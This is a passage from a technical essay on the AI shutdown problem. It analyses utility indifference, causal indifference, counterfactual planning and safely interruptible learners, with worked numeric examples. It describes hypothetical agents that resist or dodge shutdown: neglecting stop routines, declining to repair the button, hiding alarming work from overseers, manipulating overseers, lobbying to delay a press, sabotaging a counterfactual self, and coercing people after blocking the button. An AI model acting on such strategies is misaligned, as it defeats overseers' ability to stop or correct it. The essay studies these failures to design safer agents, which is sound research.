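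The shortest comment, that shutdown can be evidence of low utility, is perhaps the most damaging. Suppose that a project is worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and that people press the button exactly when it fails. Careless work succeeds 10% of the time, while careful work succeeds 90% of the time but reduces utility by 1.

| | U_N without a press | U_N after a press | Probability of no press | Actual value |
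|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless work | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Careful work | 9 | −1 | 0.9 | 8 |

Careless work is better by 1 in both cases, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer it. An agent that prefers careful work gives up 1 unit for a project that works, and whether the button is pressed depends on the result. Under Audere's interpretation, however, the agent gives up that unit for a lower probability of shutdown. As stated, the weak indifference condition therefore has the same flaw as the conditional value.

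A causal version of the condition would avoid this by requiring the agent to prefer an action only if it gives more U_N both when something holds the button unpressed and when something holds it down. If the button is held unpressed, careful work scores 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 and careless work scores 1, so the agent would no longer prefer careless work.

The preferences are still circular after this change. In the courier's story, each payoff depends only on the action and on which country wins, so fixing the winner from outside gives the same figures as learning who won, and the same four preferences follow. This objection counts against the formulation of weak indifference but does not resolve the conflict with sane betting.

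Audere also offers an independent argument for the condition. Start from a demand that may seem more natural: if two actions, A and B, give the same expected U_N after a press and the same expected U_N without one, the agent should be indifferent between them. Audere proves that any agent that satisfies this and bets sanely must also satisfy weak indifference, if its preferences are transitive:

1. Suppose that A is better than B both after a press and without one.
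2. Construct a third action, C, with the same two expected values as A and the same probability of a press as B.
3. C then has a higher expected U_N than B, so a sane bettor prefers C to B.
4. A and C differ only in the probability of a press, so the agent is indifferent between them.
5. The agent therefore prefers A to B.

A reader asked how to construct C, and no one in the thread answered. Such an action may not exist in a particular situation. The argument probably also needs to assume that the agent's preference between A and B doesn't depend on what else is available, so that one can imagine adding C to the options without changing that preference. The courier proof doesn't rely on this step because it assumes weak indifference directly.

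### Whether randomizing avoids the circle

NS and SN tie for the highest expected utility, 0.8. One reader argued that picking either one would favor an outcome of the war, but that the agent could toss a fair coin to choose between them. Its expected utility would still be 0.8, and Northland's overall chance of winning would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, so the agent could claim to be unbiased.

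The coin does give the agent a good choice in this problem. Whichever country wins, the agent has bet on it 90% of the time, so it expects 0.8 after the hazard fee. None of the four original actions does better in both cases.

But the agent still influences the war. Whichever way the coin lands, it pays the fee to send its courier to the country it has bet against. Only the average probability stays at one half. In the shutdown case, the agent spends resources to alarm people half the time and to reassure them the other half, whichever suits its plans.

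The agent also keeps all four preferences in the circle when it flips the coin. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) defines an agent as preferring one option to another if it would always choose the first from the pair, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random. By this definition, the randomizing agent lacks a preference between NS and SN, which neither condition ranks. But it must still choose SS every time when offered only NS and SS, and it must always choose the preferred option in each of the other three pairs.

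This causes trouble once the coin has landed. If it selects NS, the agent would rather switch to SS, since weak indifference ranks SS higher. To benefit from the coin, the agent has to carry out a choice it no longer prefers. Such an agent is possible, since Thornley argues in another context that designers only need agents that can make a plan and stick to it, even if some philosophers call this irrational. The reader also noticed that the tie is fragile, because if SN were worth slightly more than NS, the agent would have to choose between maximizing expected utility and keeping the coin fair.

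Thornley proposes solving the shutdown problem with agents that have incomplete preferences. Such an agent can avoid the circle by lacking one of the four preferences, but it then violates the condition that requires that preference.

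## Failure to prepare for shutdown

Preparing for shutdown is a kind of insurance. It uses resources whether or not anyone presses the button, and it helps only if someone does. An agent that turns down the insurance policy in the previous section will therefore also decline to prepare. The agent lost only paperclips by refusing the policy, but a badly prepared shutdown can hurt people. The shutdown utility function, U_S, is meant to measure that harm, yet under utility indifference it does not affect the agent's first action.

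### The heavy machinery

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that, at the start of a construction project, will write the software that controls all the heavy machinery. The agent could write the software so that the machines stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button. This would take a little time and computing power, so their Theorem 6 implies that the agent won't do it.

Take two first actions, A and B. A has the higher conditional value, by an amount ε, and B has the higher expected U_S after a press, by an amount δ:

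ε = E[U_N | no press; A] − E[U_N | no press; B] > 0

δ = E[U_S | press; B] − E[U_S | press; A] > 0

The theorem states that the agent prefers A, however small ε is and however large δ is. The proof is short. The correction term makes the expected utility of every first action equal to its conditional value, so:

E[U; A] − E[U; B] = ε > 0

The harm δ does not appear in the result. To illustrate, suppose the project is worth 100 under U_N, a stop routine lowers U_N by 0.01, and machines that keep running after a button press lower U_S by 1,000.

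| | With a stop routine | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| U_N without a press | 99.99 | 100 |
| U_S after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction term | 99.99 − 0 = 99.99 | 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100 |
| Total utility after a press | 99.99 | 100 |

The correction subtracts the U_S that the agent expects after a press. Without the stop routine, that value is −1,000, so the correction adds 1,000. This cancels the agent's loss from the machines running on, and the agent keeps the 0.01 it saved by leaving out the routine. It therefore counts the omission as a gain even after a press. If the machines did a million times more damage, the correction would grow to match.

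An agent that combined U_N and U_S without the correction would include the stop routine whenever the chance of a press was above 1 in 100,001, assuming the routine didn't affect that chance. It would also have reason to prevent the press, since it expects utility of about 100 without a press and at most 0 with one. The correction removes both the incentive to prevent the press and the incentive to include the stop routine.

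Arbital traces the failure to the minus sign in front of U_S and recommends being suspicious of any formula that subtracts a utility function. Neither of the designer's two options works over many time steps. If the agent recalculates the correction as it goes, its present version will disapprove of the corrections its later versions use. If the utility function includes all the later corrections from the start, the agent plans as though U_N were its whole goal. An agent that can edit its own code then has no reason to keep its shutdown function, and would delete it to free a little memory. The proof that the agent obeys U_S after the button is pressed assumes that the agent still has this code.

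If the stop routine cost nothing, the agent would be indifferent to including it. If customers paid extra for machines that stop on command, the agent would include the routine to earn that money.

Switching from conditioning to intervention doesn't help, because the interventional values are also 100 and 99.99. Soares and colleagues write, without giving the argument, that Armstrong's version of utility indifference avoids this failure. The formula Fallenstein later gave for that version doesn't support this claim in the three-step model, because it also subtracts the expected U_S, which again cancels U_S out of the agent's ranking of first actions.

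### Keeping the button in working order

Soares and colleagues informally describe a corrigible agent as one that repairs safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tells the programmers. Their five formal desiderata are weaker. The second rules out an incentive to prevent the button from being pressed, but none requires an incentive to ensure that it can be pressed. Thorstad also leaves repair out of his version of the shutdown problem.

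Suppose a wire in the button has come loose and fixing it would reduce U_N by 0.01. The agent won't fix it, because the repair changes only the probability that the agent will observe a press, and the agent never gives up U_N to change that probability alone. Theorem 6 covers equipment that the agent needs only after a press, such as a program that suspends it to disk. Carey and Everitt criticize utility indifference partly for this reason. They write that such an agent may have no incentive to preserve apparatus it uses only during shutdown, to make sure it receives correct instructions, or to avoid building subagents that won't stop.

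*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses small games to show how little it takes for an agent to abandon its shutdown button. The agents learn what a person values and act on it. The agent shuts down on command if it passes through a "button state", but it can also bypass that state. There is a 10% chance that the programmers gave it a reward function with a sign error. In half of those cases, it will do 50 units of damage unless somebody shuts it down.

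Carey gives this agent a naive form of indifference, in which it receives for shutting down whatever it would have expected from continuing once it had reached the button state. If going around the button is slightly worse for the agent, it stays within reach of the button, and people can get a positive expected result. If going around is slightly better, for example because the agent can reuse the button's materials or computing resources, the faulty agent avoids the button. No strategy then gives people a positive expected result, since the damage alone contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5. Carey notes that the games also apply to subagents, because the route around the button can represent the agent removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown.

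A more exact form of indifference would give the agent the same utility whether or not it avoided the button. Carey objects that the agent would then often have no single best action. People could break the ties, but ties would arise wherever the agent could affect its chance of being shut down. It would defer to people in all those situations, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

An agent that maximizes the conditional value will sometimes give up value to repair a button, but for a bad reason. In the earlier choice between two projects, an agent with a broken button picks the safe one, worth 8. If the button works and people press it after every failure, the risky project's conditional value rises from 6 to 10. The agent would therefore give up as much as 2 units of value to repair the button and then start the risky project.

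### Why the fourth and fifth desiderata clash

Soares and colleagues argue that the failure follows from their own requirements. An agent that cared only about U_N and was certain that nobody would press the button would leave out the stop routine, because including it would lower U_N by 0.01. If "otherwise maximize U_N" means behaving exactly like that agent until the button is pressed, their own agent has to leave it out too. But the fourth desideratum is that the agent should have an incentive to build subagents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands. No agent can meet both requirements whenever obedience lowers U_N.

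In a footnote, Soares and colleagues reject giving the fourth desideratum absolute priority, because an agent that put preserving its ability to shut down above everything else would spend valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down if asked. Suppose that its shutdown routine has a 1% chance of failing and that each inspection halves the remaining chance. The chance falls to 0.5%, then 0.25%, but never reaches zero, so the agent would always have a reason to inspect again and would never start its task.

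The agent therefore needs a rate at which to trade U_N against U_S. Soares and colleagues leave open how much time and effort it should be willing to spend. If the probability of a press is p, the stop routine saves 1,000p on average, so a sensible builder would spend more on it when a press was more likely. But an agent that takes p into account usually also gains by changing p, and any repair has to overcome this difficulty.

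An agent that gives up some utility under U_N to remain stoppable incurs what Thorstad calls a safety tax, a loss of performance caused by a safety measure. He argues that whether such a loss is worth accepting depends on how strongly real systems resist shutdown, and why.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* adds a separate penalty term to the indifference correction and rewrites the fifth desideratum to let the agent behave slightly differently from one that simply pursues its normal goal. With this exception, it claims to meet the fourth desideratum and an additional requirement that the shutdown succeed. The claim depends on some physical design measures and on a world that isn't actively hostile to the agent's efforts to avoid the penalty.

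Soares and colleagues had already considered explicit penalties, including one for building new agents without shutdown buttons, and were generally against them. They worried mainly that if an agent already had a reason to do the forbidden thing, a penalty would lead it to search for exotic ways of getting the same result that the designer's definition didn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. The objection is weaker here because the agent has only a slight reason to leave out the stop routine. It would be stronger if making the machines stoppable meant giving up a tenth of the project.

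### Fixed weights and the asteroid

Fixed weights, such as the 0.75 and 0.25 in Arbital's lottery example, make the agent care about U_S. Arbital calls this naive utility mixing:

Score(a) = 0.75 × E[U_N | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press; a]

With the stop routine, the construction project scores 0.75 × 99.99 + 0.25 × 0 = 74.99. Without it, the score is 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 1,000 = −175, so the agent now writes the stop routine. It also has no reason to change the overall probability of a press, because that probability doesn't appear in the formula.

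For the same reason, the agent prepares no more for a likely press than for an unlikely one. With these weights, it will give up as much as 333 units of U_N to save 1,000 units of U_S. If the real chance of a press is one in a million, that saving averages about 0.001 units.

A worse problem is that the formula still conditions on the button, so the agent can again manage the news by making the press depend on events it does nothing to change. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. Let U_N be 100 if it misses and 0 if it strikes, and let U_S be 0 for a clean shutdown in either case. If the agent does nothing about the asteroid, it scores 0.75 × (0.01 × 100) = 0.75. If it takes control of the button and commits to pressing it exactly when the asteroid strikes, the asteroid misses in every world without a press, and the score rises to 0.75 × 100 = 75. An ordinary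 agent would have an expected utility of 75 if the chance of a strike were 25%, but here the chance is still 99%.

The commitment also removes the agent's reason to do anything useful about the asteroid. Suppose it could launch a rocket that would raise the chance of a miss to 60%. Without the commitment, the rocket would bring its score to 45. With the commitment, the score is 75 whether or not it launches the rocket, so it won't give up even 0.01 of its score to launch it.

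Arbital points out that fixed weights do avoid one other error. An agent that simply joined U_N and U_S might notice that an asteroid strike is terrible under U_N but harmless under U_S, and try to get itself shut down so that U_S applies. With fixed weights, the agent wants the button pressed only in the worlds where the asteroid strikes.

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered setting the weights to the true probability of a press without giving the agent a motive to change it. Their agent looks for a "stable" action. It treats the probability of a press as fixed, finds the best action, and then checks that this action really does produce that probability. With ordinary conditioning, there may be no such action. Arbital illustrates this with the asteroid:

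1. The agent starts by assuming a 10% chance of a press. If it commits to pressing the button when the asteroid strikes, a strike seems only 10% likely.
2. This commitment makes a press 99% likely, because a strike is 99% likely.
3. With the weights at 99% and 1%, the agent does better to press when the asteroid misses, which makes a strike seem only 1% likely.
4. That commitment makes a press 1% likely, so the agent does better to press when the asteroid strikes, and the reasoning starts again from step 2.

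Olah and Taylor's actual proposal breaks this cycle by putting the press inside do().

### Causal indifference

Carey and Everitt use the same idea with equal weights, and they call the method causal indifference. The agent chooses its whole policy, covering what it does before and after the instruction, to maximize:

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

Including the stop routine scores 99.99 + 0 = 99.99, and leaving it out scores 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the agent includes it. In the asteroid example, the score is 1 with or without the commitment. Launching the rocket raises the score to 60.

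In *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, Taylor predicts that this agent will also keep its options open by acquiring resources before the moment when somebody might press the button, and postponing important decisions until afterwards, when it knows which goal applies. An agent that assumed nobody would press the button would see no value in waiting to find out.

Carey and Everitt's Proposition 17 gives conditions under which the method works. The result it guarantees, which they call shutdown instructability, has three parts:

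- Obedience: if the shutdown instruction is imposed by an intervention, the agent and all its subagents shut down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the person asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information available to them, letting the agent continue has a lower expected value for people than shutting it down.
- Caution: shutting the agent down has an expected value for people of at least 0. This rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant person would never dare to switch it off.

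Here "value for people" means a third utility function, which describes what the person actually wants and which the designers may not know. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy with all three properties has an expected value for people of at least 0.

In the proposition, U_S is −k if any part of the agent keeps running and 0 if everything stops. If the highest-scoring policies ensure vigilance and are cautious for every k above some level, and at least one obedient policy exists, then causal indifference produces a shutdown instructable policy for some value of k.

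The proof amounts to choosing a large enough k. Suppose that expected U_N always lies between −100 and 100, and that every policy that isn't fully obedient has at least a 1% chance of failing to shut down. A disobedient policy scores at most 100 − 0.01k, and an obedient one scores at least −100. If k is above 20,000, every obedient policy scores higher than every disobedient one.

Their Proposition 16 is the corresponding result for utility indifference, and it needs more favorable circumstances:

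| | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to obey | Every first decision the method might choose must leave it intact | Some policy must preserve it |
| Vigilance | Must hold for every policy whose first decision the method might choose | Must hold for the highest-scoring policies |
| Caution | Must hold for every possible policy | Must hold for the highest-scoring policies |
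| Probability of each instruction | Must be above zero | No requirement |
| Obedience guaranteed | To shutdown instructions that actually occur | Also to instructions imposed from outside |

The construction project does not meet the requirement for utility indifference in the first row. Leaving out the stop routine maximizes the conditional value, and nothing the agent does later will stop the machines. Causal indifference requires only that a working stop routine can be written.

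The large k used in the proof also brings back the problem of an agent that puts preparing for shutdown above everything else. With k at 20,000, a 1% chance of failing to shut down lowers the agent's expected utility by 200, as much as the whole range of U_N. In the model this does no harm, because the second condition provides a policy that is certain to obey, and the agent can stop preparing once it has found one. On a real building site, nothing is certain to work, so the agent would keep preparing. It would give up as much as 10 units of U_N, a tenth of the project's value, for an inspection that reduced the chance of failure from 0.1% to 0.05%. With a smaller k, the agent would give up less for such inspections, but the proof would no longer guarantee obedience.

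Another difficulty in setting k came up when readers of *Corrigibility* discussed a similar repair. The agent is most likely to sacrifice stoppability when a great deal of U_N is at stake, and those are also the most dangerous cases. It might decide, for example, that it had to take over the world to save it, and that making its army of subagents stoppable would add too much risk of failure. If the designer scaled up U_S enough to prevent this, U_S would dominate the agent's small everyday decisions. The reader who raised the problem thought that a well-designed U_S could solve it by penalizing large failures much more heavily than small ones. That would make U_S even harder to write, and Soares and colleagues already considered it hard.

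The assumption about vigilance is the weakest part of the result. Causal indifference removes the agent's reason to influence the instruction, but it gives the agent no reason to keep people well informed. Carey and Everitt show this with an agent that can manipulate its overseer. The overseer wants a shutdown half the time and would normally ask for one, but may not ask after being manipulated. The agent gets some reward from the manipulation itself. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the overseer and then follow whatever instruction they receive. The overseer's expected value is −1/4, which is worse than the 0 from shutting the agent down.

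### Warning signs

People usually show signs of alarm before they press a shutdown button. An agent that noticed these signs could avoid starting new work, make its equipment safe and perhaps shut down early. Causal indifference makes the agent prepare for a press in general, but prevents it from using evidence that a press is coming.

In a simple game, Olah and Taylor's agent sees a fair coin land and makes either a paperclip or a staple. Somebody then presses the button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 2, but only if the button is pressed, and a staple is worth 1, but only if it isn't. The agent should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, but it ignores the coin.

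The chance of a press is one half whatever the agent does, so the proposed rule gives each case a weight of one half:

| Policy | Score under the rule | Actual expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip after heads, staple after tails | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Always a paperclip | 1 | 1 |
| Always a staple | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Staple after heads, paperclip after tails | 0.75 | 0 |

The rule selects "always a paperclip" and gives the best and worst policies the same score. The intervention removes the link between the coin and the button, so the agent doesn't treat heads as evidence that the button will be pressed.

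An agent that maximizes the conditional value goes wrong in a different way. If only the staple counts under U_N and the agent chooses its policy before the coin lands, it considers only the worlds without a press, where the coin always lands tails. So it plans to make a staple after tails and doesn't care what it makes after heads.

One response to the game was that the agent is behaving as intended, because the coin matters only through its effect on the button, and the designer wanted the agent to ignore effects through the button. The reply was that designers also want the agent to react to events that predict a press, without trying to influence the press. Such an agent would take people's preparations to shut it down as a sign that its goal was wrong, and begin a safe shutdown before it did more damage.

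The agent also ignores what its own behavior implies about whether people will press the button. In another example from the same discussion, it has ten turns, and on each it can make a paperclip or shut down for the rest of the game. People press the button once it has made eight paperclips. Its utility is the number of paperclips if nobody ever presses the button, and the number of turns it spends shut down if somebody does. It could get a utility of 7 by making seven paperclips and then shutting down. According to one participant's calculation, the stable policy is instead to shut down immediately with a probability of 4/9 and otherwise make paperclips until people press the button. Shutting down immediately looks attractive to the agent because it gives a press a weight of 5/9 even then, although nobody would press the button if it had shut down immediately. The policy's actual expected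 utility is 10/9.

A designer might let the weights follow the evidence, so that the agent gave a press more weight after seeing people frown. This would be safe if the evidence were a coin toss, which the agent can't influence, but it can influence whether people frown. Suppose that continued work is worth 10 and a clean shutdown 0, and that the chance of a press is 90% after a frown and 10% otherwise. The agent then expects 1 after a frown and 9 without one, so it would give up as much as 8 units to keep people from frowning, whether by behaving well or by hiding what it was doing. A correction term for frowns would remove that incentive, but it would also compensate the agent for being badly prepared when a frown came, just as the original correction compensates it for being badly prepared for a press.

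## Competence in a world where the button is never pressed

An agent that ignores the chance of the button being pressed neglects its shutdown equipment and can also plan its ordinary work badly. Suppose it has two plans for the same project. Plan A yields 10 units of U_N when the project ends, but nothing if somebody interrupts it. Plan B yields 4 units halfway through and another 4 at the end. People may press the button just after the halfway point, with a probability p that neither plan affects.

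Without a press, A is worth 10 and B is worth 8, so the agent chooses A whatever p is. The actual values are:

Plan A: (1 − p) × 10 = 10 − 10p

Plan B: 4 + (1 − p) × 4 = 8 − 4p

B has the higher actual value once p exceeds one third.

| Probability of a press | Actual value of A | Actual value of B | Loss from choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 7.6 | None |
| 1/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | None |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
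| 0.9 | 1 | 4.4 | 3.4 |

The agent may know p exactly and still choose A. Conditioning and intervention give the same result here because the press is unrelated to the project. In a world where nobody ever presses the button, no agent could do better than this one. How well it does in the real world depends on how likely a press is and how differently its options turn out after one.

### A bound on the loss

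Write N(a) for the expected U_N of an action if nobody presses the button, and Y(a) for its expected U_N if somebody does. If every action leads to the same press probability p, then:

Actual value of a = (1 − p) × N(a) + p × Y(a)

Let A be the action that the agent chooses and B the action with the highest actual value. The agent loses:

(1 − p) × [N(B) − N(A)] + p × [Y(B) − Y(A)]

The first bracket cannot be positive, because the agent chose A for having the highest N. The loss is therefore at most p × [Y(B) − Y(A)], which is at most p times the gap between the best and worst outcomes after a press, as measured by Y, among the available actions.

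For the two plans, the spread is 4 − 0 = 4, so the agent can lose at most 4p. At p = 0.5 that limit is 2, but the agent loses only 1 because B yields 2 less than A if nobody presses the button. If B yielded 5.99 at the end instead of 4, the plans would almost tie without a press, and the agent would lose nearly the full 4p by choosing A.

The same bound applies to the earlier bad bets. The paperclip bet has a spread of a million, so at p = 0.5 the agent can lose at most 500,000 paperclips, and it loses 499,999.5. At a press probability of one in a million, it can lose at most one paperclip. The bound holds even for the mechanical arm, provided that the arm doesn't change the overall probability of a press. Suppose that people press at random half the time, and that an arm that takes 4 units to build would instead press on tails and block everyone on heads. After a press, the agent expects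 5 without the arm and −4 with it, so building the arm can lose it at most 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 units, and the actual loss is 4.

A designer can limit the damage by making presses rare or by narrowing the spread. Plan A does badly because half-finished work is worth nothing, so the agent would lose less if it could choose only among plans whose partial results survive an interruption.

### When the agent's work provokes the press

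The bound fails if the agent's actions change p. Suppose that the agent can do a job in three ways, and that a press always leaves U_N at 0:

| Method | U_N without a press | Probability of a press | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, in full view | 10 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Fast, hidden from the overseers | 9.95 | 0.01 | 9.85 |
| Slow and unalarming | 9.9 | 0.01 | 9.80 |

All three methods have the same value after a press, so the spread is 0 and the bound would allow no loss. But the agent works fast in full view and gets 1, when the slow method would have given it 9.8.

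A weaker bound survives. Assume that no option does better after a press than the agent's choice, A, does without one. Then no option can have an actual value above N(A), and the actual value of A falls short of N(A) by exactly:

P(press; A) × [N(A) − Y(A)]

The agent can lose no more than this, which in the example is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The limit is not very reassuring, because the agent's choice determines the probability of a press and may push it close to 1.

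A designer might respond by penalizing the agent for provoking presses, subtracting c times the probability of a press from each score. The fast, open method then scores 10 − 0.9c, the hidden one 9.95 − 0.01c, and the slow one 9.9 − 0.01c. Once c is above about 0.056, the agent switches from the open method to the hidden one. No value of c makes it prefer the slow method, because the hidden and slow methods are equally likely to provoke a press.

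Under any such penalty, the agent will give up as much as c × p units of U_N to reduce the probability of a press by p, and the second desideratum rules out this incentive. Penalizing only the presses that the agent's behavior caused doesn't help, since the agent can avoid those by concealing alarming behavior. The actual value already includes a penalty of this kind, because a shutdown destroys work.

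### The case for ignoring the probability of a press

An agent that maximizes actual value has to know whether p is above one third to choose correctly between plans A and B. That may be hard to estimate, since it depends on how people will react to work they haven't seen yet. An agent that compares only 10 with 8 doesn't need the estimate. If presses are unrelated to the task, it also gains nothing by studying how close its overseers are to pressing the button.

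The agent also gains nothing by changing how close people are to pressing the button. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* applies this to a society that has to discover that an agent is misbehaving, argue about it and decide what to do. An agent that is indifferent to the button doesn't care how long this takes, while one that isn't has a reason to find loopholes and delay every step.

The standard is cheap when presses are rare and unrelated to the task. If one run in a thousand ends in a press, an agent choosing among options with a spread of 4 loses at most 0.004 units on average. Often it loses nothing, because ignoring the press leads to the wrong choice only if:

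p × [Y(B) − Y(A)] > (1 − p) × [N(A) − N(B)]

The loss itself may also matter less than the bound suggests, since the bound measures it in U_N and people often press the button because U_N is wrong. Suppose a mistake in U_N makes the agent clear a forest that people want to keep. Under plan B, it fells part of the forest by the halfway point, while under plan A it spends that time preparing. An agent that maximized actual value would switch from A to B as a press became more likely, to fell some trees before people could stop it. An agent that sticks to A wastes its time as measured by U_N, but the forest is still standing when people press the button. This argument doesn't help when people press for an unrelated reason, such as maintenance, because the lost work is then a real loss.

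### Learners that do not learn from interruptions

Some agents meet the standard without a correction term because of the way they learn. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied agents that learn from rewards and whose actions people sometimes override, for instance by making them output zeros for three rounds. According to Arbital's summary of the results, such an agent counts as interruptible if it doesn't learn to prevent people from pressing the button that triggers the override.

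Q-learning passes this test because it estimates values as if the agent will always act optimally later. Sarsa, a similar method, instead uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes. Both discount that later value and add it to the immediate reward.

Suppose a robot can take a corridor to a room where its best action is worth 10 and standing idle is worth 2. There is no reward on the way, and the discount factor is 0.9. Half the time, somebody interrupts the robot in the room and makes it stand idle. A longer route, where nobody interrupts, is worth 7.

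- With Q-learning, the robot values the corridor at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and keeps using it.
- With Sarsa, the corridor is worth 9 without an interruption and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 with one. The estimate settles around 5.4, and the robot learns to take the longer route.

Sarsa has learned what actually happens in the corridor, so it avoids the place where people can interrupt it. The Q-learner averages 5.4 when it could have got 7, which is the same kind of mistake as choosing plan A when a button press is likely.

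Armstrong and O'Rourke give the correction Sarsa needs. After an interruption, the designer adds the discounted difference between the value of the action the agent would have taken and the value of the one it was made to take. Here that is 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 7.2, which raises 1.8 to 9, so the robot values the corridor as a Q-learner does. Q-learning needs no correction because its estimate doesn't depend on which action the agent actually takes next.

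Orseau and Armstrong also examined AIXI, an idealized agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment. According to Arbital, AIXI is interruptible for much the same reason as a Q-learner, since it assumes when planning that its future versions will take whichever action earns the most reward. Orseau and Armstrong also proved that Q-learning, the corrected Sarsa and a modified AIXI keep some of their guarantees of eventually approaching optimal behavior when they are interrupted.

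These results cover agents that cannot modify themselves and do not reason about how an interruption would affect their goals. Arbital attributes their success to a limitation that a more general AI would probably not have, since a Q-learner cannot conceive of being interrupted and so never anticipates it. News reports treated the paper as a general solution to the off-switch problem, though as far as Arbital's writers knew, neither author had claimed this.

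Armstrong and O'Rourke extend the correction to an agent that does foresee the change. Their agent pursues one reward function, R, until a fixed time and another, R′, afterwards. At the switch it receives the same kind of bonus and penalty as in utility indifference, computed from R and R′. They prove that it behaves optimally for R until the switch and for R′ from then on. Since the switch is certain, the agent spends the whole first period preparing for a future under R that will not happen.

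They also notice that the agent would lose nothing by deleting the correction, because the correction makes its total expected reward independent of what it will earn under R′. To fix this, they suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected reward under R′, which gives the agent a small stake in what happens after the switch. They expect its behavior to stay nearly the same. But the time of the switch is fixed in their model, so the agent cannot change it to benefit from that stake.

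### A simulated car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* describes an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step, it can build 10 petrol cars, worth 2 each, or 10 electric cars, worth 1 each. By the end of step 6, people no longer want petrol cars and press a button that changes the value of each new one to −2. The agent can also use a step to lobby for an earlier or later press, but it can then build only 9 petrol cars in that step. It predicts its small world perfectly.

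Without a correction, the agent lobbies to delay the button press whenever lobbying has any effect. With the paper's correction, it builds petrol cars until step 6 and electric cars afterwards, and it never lobbies, even in a simulation where each lobbying action could move the press by five steps.

The agent can make bad investments because it plans as if the button will never be pressed. In the simulation, it gets a chance to give up one step's production to improve the assembly line, after which it can build 20 petrol cars per step. If this chance comes in step 6, the agent takes it and gives up 10 cars worth 20 in total. People press the button at the end of that step, so the agent never uses the improvement.

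The agent also passes up a worthwhile improvement. In another run, it can upgrade the line in step 3 so that the line builds 20 electric cars per step. It declines because, until the button is pressed, 20 electric cars are worth no more to it than 10 petrol cars. After the press, the upgrade would have added 10 units per step, which would have made up for the lost production within four steps even with the simulation's 10% discount per step. The paper accepts this inefficiency for the sake of safety.

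In a further simulation, the designer multiplies the correction by 0.9, so the agent's expected utility after a press is nine tenths of its normal value plus one tenth of its shutdown value. The agent now cares slightly about the press, which is enough to stop it from building a second assembly line that ignores the button, but also enough to make it lobby for a later press in two of the time steps.

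The paper also tests the mechanical arm. The agent can gamble a step's production, getting 20 cars if it wins and none if it loses, and the arm presses the button after a loss. With a version of the 2015 correction, the agent gambles at every tested chance of winning, from 30% to 70%. With the new correction, it declines whenever the chance is below 50%. The new correction compares futures starting from the moment of the press, when the gamble is already over, so the agent cannot use the button to exclude its losses.

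The paper also proves, for many time steps, the kind of equivalence that Soares and colleagues proved for three: the corrected agent acts on the normal reward function before a press (plus the penalty for letting its shutdown equipment fail) and on the shutdown reward function afterwards. The proof makes three assumptions:

1. The best available action never alters the agent's reward function.
2. Rewards do not depend on which reward function the agent holds.
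3. Nothing else in the world depends on that either.

Dropping the third assumption leads to a failure the paper calls virtual self-sabotage. The correction subtracts what an imagined agent with only the shutdown reward function would earn after the press. Because the real agent has the full, combined function, it can build a device that inspects the agent's computer and slows down electric car production only if it finds the shutdown function alone. The device never harms the real agent but reduces what the imagined one would earn, so the correction subtracts less and the real agent's total goes up. In the simulations, the agent builds the device and then lobbies for an earlier press to collect the gain sooner. An improved correction prevents this by giving the imagined agent the same combined function as the real one, so the device has no difference to detect.

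### Planning in one world and acting in another

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, does without a correction term. Holtman, who also wrote the car factory paper, separates the world in which the agent acts from the world in which it plans:

1. A learning system uses the agent's observations to build a model that predicts the real world.
2. The agent's software uses the model to construct a planning world, where pressing the stop button has no effect on the agent.
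3. The software finds the action with the highest expected reward in the planning world.
4. The agent performs that action in the real world. If somebody has pressed the real button, it does nothing from then on.

This agent chooses plan A because nothing can interrupt the project in the world it plans for. It doesn't need a utility function for shutdown, because the software stops it directly.

The design separates two kinds of competence. The model is good if its predictions match the real world, whatever the agent's goal. The choice of action is good if it earns a high reward in the planning world. Holtman uses this distinction to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the button interferes with its reward and remove the button. The planner maximizes that reward only in the planning world, where the button doesn't interfere with it. Better predictions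 make the planning world more accurate in every respect except the one the designer changed on purpose.

Holtman argues from causal diagrams and runs no simulations in the paper. The main rule is that an agent is indifferent to a variable if no chain of arrows leads from the agent's decisions through that variable to its reward. A designer can always create indifference by deleting arrows. Deleting the reward would also work but would make the agent useless, so Holtman describes the real task as choosing changes that keep the agent's behavior in the real world as useful as possible.

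Even if the stop button has no effect on the agent in its planning world, it still affects how people there behave. Holtman imagines an agent that makes paperclips and considers threatening to kill everyone who won't help. People in the planning world still believe the button works, so the threat is more effective if the agent first blocks their access to it. Holtman's partial answer is a second safety device that stops the agent if its expected reward in the planning world rises above a set limit. A plan to coerce all of humanity might have such a high expected reward that the device would stop the agent before it took the first step, but the agent would go ahead if the expected reward were below the limit.

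Designers can alter the planning world in other ways. Another of Holtman's agents keeps acting indefinitely but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it ignores any benefit that would arrive after those steps. If its horizon ended halfway through the project, it would score plan B at 4 and plan A at 0. It would choose B even if nobody were ever going to press the button, and end up with 2 units fewer than A would have given it.

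### An oracle whose answers nobody reads

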